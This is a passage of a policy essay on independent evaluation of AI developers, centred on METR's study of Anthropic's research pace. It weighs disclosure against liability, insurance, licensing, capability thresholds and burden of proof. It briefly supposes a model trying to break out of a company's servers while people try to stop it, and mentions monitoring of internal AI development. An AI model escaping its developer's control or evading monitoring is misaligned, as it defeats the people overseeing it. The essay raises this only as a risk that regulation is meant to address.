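The evaluator should also say whether the withheld evidence made it more or less confident. An estimate may stay at two while its range narrows from 1.1–2.9 to 1.7–2.3, and a reader who saw only the central figure would wrongly conclude that the evidence had added nothing. If the evaluators disagree, they could publish each person's estimate anonymously. An average would hide the disagreement, since a team split evenly between 1.3 and 2.7 has the same average as one that unanimously chose two.

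Evaluators should disclose conflicts even when no money changes hands. METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that AI companies give it free access and tokens. In the November study, it used its free tokens mostly to analyze data. Readers need to know this to judge whether it matters, though they may decide that it matters little, particularly since METR publicly criticized the company that supplied the tokens.

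### A smaller gap for METR, and a different one for the public

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. The November study largely closed that gap for the pace of Anthropic's research. Some gaps remained because Anthropic withheld a few items and METR couldn't freely use the newest models. But much of METR's remaining uncertainty was about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about that too.

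In August, the public had to take Anthropic's word for how fast the company was progressing. In November, they could take METR's word instead. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer and had already corrected the impression that Anthropic's public report gave. But the public still cannot see the evidence, and the small group that has seen it excludes even some of METR's own staff, such as Cotra.

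Anthropic could widen that group without publishing the evidence by letting a second team read the full report in confidence and state whether it agreed. If the two teams' errors were independent, a second finding of a doubling would raise the distrustful reader's estimate in the earlier example from 44% to about 60%. The errors wouldn't be entirely independent, because both teams would use Anthropic's data, but the second team could still catch faulty reasoning by the first.

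The second reader could also be a government. thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but lawmakers would need experts to interpret what they received and a way to keep it from leaking to rivals.

McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace. That analysis could fill in some of what METR had to leave out. But if Anthropic withholds the same evidence again, the public will have a second conclusion and still be unable to check METR's.

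## What disclosure leaves undone even when it is complete

Suppose Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's November study and anyone could read all 100 pages. Readers could check METR's reasoning, but they might still not know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Even readers who agreed with the whole study might have no way to make Anthropic change what it does.

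### What the newest tests can't settle

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, uses harder material but still rates difficulty by how long a task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement.

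In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

Models are getting better at judgement too, though it is hard to say how fast. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to mark the answers and may disagree, and it can take years to learn whether a new research direction was good.

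The coding estimates are also less certain than they look. METR takes a task's length to be the average time of the people who completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people or none had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from 4 to 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, which matters a great deal for a rule that takes effect at a fixed horizon.

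OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the successes were independent, an agent would complete all three without help only 7% of the time.

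In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts extrapolated from METR's tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He may be right, but success rates at work may also be low because employees explain tasks badly or hand over the ones they are stuck on. People who have seen the same figures disagree about what the gap means.

The gap could make a model seem either more or less dangerous than it is. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences METR had acknowledged between its original tasks and real ones. For instance, the tasks involved no other agents and rarely penalized mistakes. A model trying to break out of a company's servers would face people trying to stop it, and one mistake could give it away, so it might do worse than its coding score suggests. It might also do better, if it used a trick nobody had thought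 to test.

Some tests have become too easy. Anthropic had used a set of them to show that earlier models fell short of ASL-4, one of its danger levels. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that when Claude Opus 4.6 maxed them out, Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher there. They said no. An outside evaluator who read all 16 answers and interviewed each researcher would still have only the opinions of 16 Anthropic employees.

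Developers have already had to act under this kind of uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models with extra safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the companies could neither prove that the models were dangerous nor rule it out. They added the safeguards as a precaution, although the evidence did not require it.

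### How information is supposed to change conduct

Disclosure is meant to change people's behavior, but often it doesn't. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analyzed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They describe a successful policy as an "action cycle" in which people notice the information, understand it and use it in their decisions, and the company that disclosed it then notices those decisions and changes what it does.

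A 2010 law, for example, requires American chain restaurants to print calories on their menus. According to Weil, Graham and Fung in *Targeting Transparency*, the law was meant to enlist both restaurants and customers against obesity. If 60% of customers notice the number, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those order something lighter, only 6% of orders would change. The restaurant may not notice the change or think it worth a new recipe. Even perfectly accurate calorie counts could therefore fail to reduce obesity.

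### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 for restaurants to display are probably the best-known success of disclosure. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in admissions, so the restaurants themselves had apparently improved.

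The illness result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades came in, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The 20% figure is therefore poor evidence that grades prevent illness. Customers may still have responded to the cards, and the scores did go up, though more generous inspectors could also explain the rise.

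Restaurants are also a nearly ideal case for disclosure, because customers see a single letter grade at the door, just before choosing, and can eat next door instead. In an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that the lesson doesn't apply everywhere. His example was health insurers, because their customers want different things and the insurers might pursue a good grade at the expense of better care.

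Repeat customers also give a business a reason to maintain quality. An article in Choices describes further work by Jin and Leslie, who found worse hygiene in restaurants where many diners were tourists, because a restaurant gains less from a good reputation among people who won't come back. An AI company's customers do come back, and they can learn from experience whether its model writes good code, but not whether it is good at avoiding a catastrophe that has never happened.

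### Who could refuse a dangerous model

Customers have little reason to stop buying from a developer after an alarming report if the danger falls on other people. They may also be paying for the very capability that alarms an evaluator, such as skill at breaking into networks.

Investors could refuse to fund the developer. METR's November study came out while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, as Infobae noted, and Newsroom America later called the listing a blockbuster. Nobody has shown that the study affected the share price, but an investor could easily read "improving about twice as fast" as a reason to buy. The information would then have influenced the investor's decision but pushed the company in the wrong direction.

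Insurers could refuse to cover the developer, but that would stop it only if it needs insurance. Governments could forbid the model, but only if they have the power to. The European Commission has that power, but the three American states with reporting laws don't.

That leaves people who can read a report and argue about it, as many did after METR's study. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes forecasters bringing forward their predictions, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. These people understood the information and changed their minds, but none of them had the power to impose a pause.

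### Promises to act on bad news

A developer can supply the missing step itself by promising in advance what it will do. Anthropic has made such a promise about dramatic acceleration, the threshold at which its research makes two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. These steps would be useful, and an outside evaluator with access could check whether Anthropic had taken them, but they don't include slowing down.

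Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one.

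If every developer promises to pause only when it is well ahead of all the others, at most one would ever have to pause at a time, and in a close race none would. Every developer could then know that its own safeguards were inadequate, publish the evidence in full, and carry on without breaking its word. More disclosure wouldn't help, except perhaps by showing the developers that they all had a reason to agree on a joint pause.

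At the White House in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor that found a serious failure could tell the company's board, but because the accord isn't legally binding, it would give nobody the right to make the company fix the failure.

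The accord may still be somewhat useful as a starting point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's argument that the accord committed the companies to establish safety standards, and that a shared measure of capability would help. OpenAI published its own figures for such a measure even though they helped competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field can agree on common limits.

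### Rules that rely less on disclosure

Governments can also impose consequences directly through rules. Some of these rules require less information than a reader of risk reports would need, but all of them require some to work.

| Remedy | What it does | What someone still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes the developer pay for harm afterwards | That its model caused the harm and, under a negligence rule, what reasonable care would have been |
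| Compulsory insurance | Makes risky developers pay more, or stops those nobody will insure | Roughly how likely and how large the losses are |
| Licensing | Forbids training or use without permission | Who is building what, and what counts as safe enough |
| Capability threshold | Triggers a duty, such as stronger security, at a set level | How to measure the capability reliably |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Blocks the model until the developer shows that it is safe | How strong the case must be, and whether this one is strong enough |

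Liability requires the least from outsiders in advance, because the developer knows most about its model and the prospect of paying for harm gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But this incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would turn down a $500 million safeguard that removed the danger.

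Insurance shifts the job of assessing risk to an insurer, which has a better reason to ask questions. But the insurer needs to estimate a probability, and the worst harms have little history to base it on. If one expert thinks the chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 10,000 a year and another thinks it is 1 in 100, the fair annual premium is either $1 million or $100 million. The insurer also cares only about the losses it covers, and if a catastrophe costs far more than the policy limit, others bear most of the loss.

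If developers need a license to train a model, an honest company has to tell the regulator even about models it plans to use only internally. A dishonest company could still train one in secret, unless the regulator has another way to detect large training runs, such as data center records. When a company does apply, the regulator still has to rely on the same tests that METR finds hard to interpret.

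Thresholds avoid some of that argument by fixing the response beforehand, but they are only as good as the measure they use. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from large amounts of text, and leaves out everything the developer does later. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, though almost three years separate them, because most of the progress came from later training. A threshold set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have missed most of the progress made in those years.

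The burden of proof matters most when everybody is ignorant. In the earlier example, passing a dangerous model cost society 100 units and holding back a safe one cost 20. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, it is better to hold it back when

100p > 20(1 − p), which means p > 1/6, or about 17%.

Even when the developer and the regulator have shared everything, whether a model is released can depend on who has to prove what. Suppose both put the chance that the model is dangerous at 30%. The regulator can't stop the release if it has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, but the developer can't go ahead if it has to show that the chance is below 17%.

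Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to fund better tests, since it can't profit from everyone's uncertainty. But the rule can be very strict. If a dangerous model would cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the developer has to show that the chance of the model being dangerous is below about 0.2%. Today's tests may not be able to show that for any capable model, including a safe one. A government that adopts such a rule should say that it is choosing to hold back some good models, perhaps for years.

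### Transparency first, or rules first

Because so little is known, many people want transparency first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has advised the White House, jointly called it "the key to making AI go well". They argue, as quoted by Transformer, that society can't regulate deliberately if even experts don't know what companies are building. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that requiring transparency demands much less of companies than telling them what to do. A transparency requirement could therefore pass sooner, and a mistake in it would do less harm. OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to report signs that AI is accelerating their research.

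Others worry that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government almost nothing, so they choose it where another kind of rule would have done more. Etzioni (2010) argues in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* that opponents of regulation offer transparency as a substitute for it, and that transparency is not enough on its own.

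California's history fits both views. In 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the Attorney General sue over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Transparency may have displaced the stronger bill, or it may have been the option left after that bill failed. Illinois then copied much of California's law and added mandatory audits, which is some evidence that disclosure laws can lead to stricter ones. None of the three states yet requires a developer to stop when it finds something dangerous.

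The disagreement is partly about timing, and a law can avoid some of it by attaching a duty to each disclosure from the start. In the earlier case of the internal model that could break into a company network, the law could require the developer to report the result promptly and restrict the model until an outside team had tested the monitoring. The regulator wouldn't have to work out how dangerous the model was before the restriction took effect. It would have to know that the developer had run the capability test, and it would need somebody competent to judge the monitoring. The law would also have to make the capability test compulsory so that developers didn't skip it.
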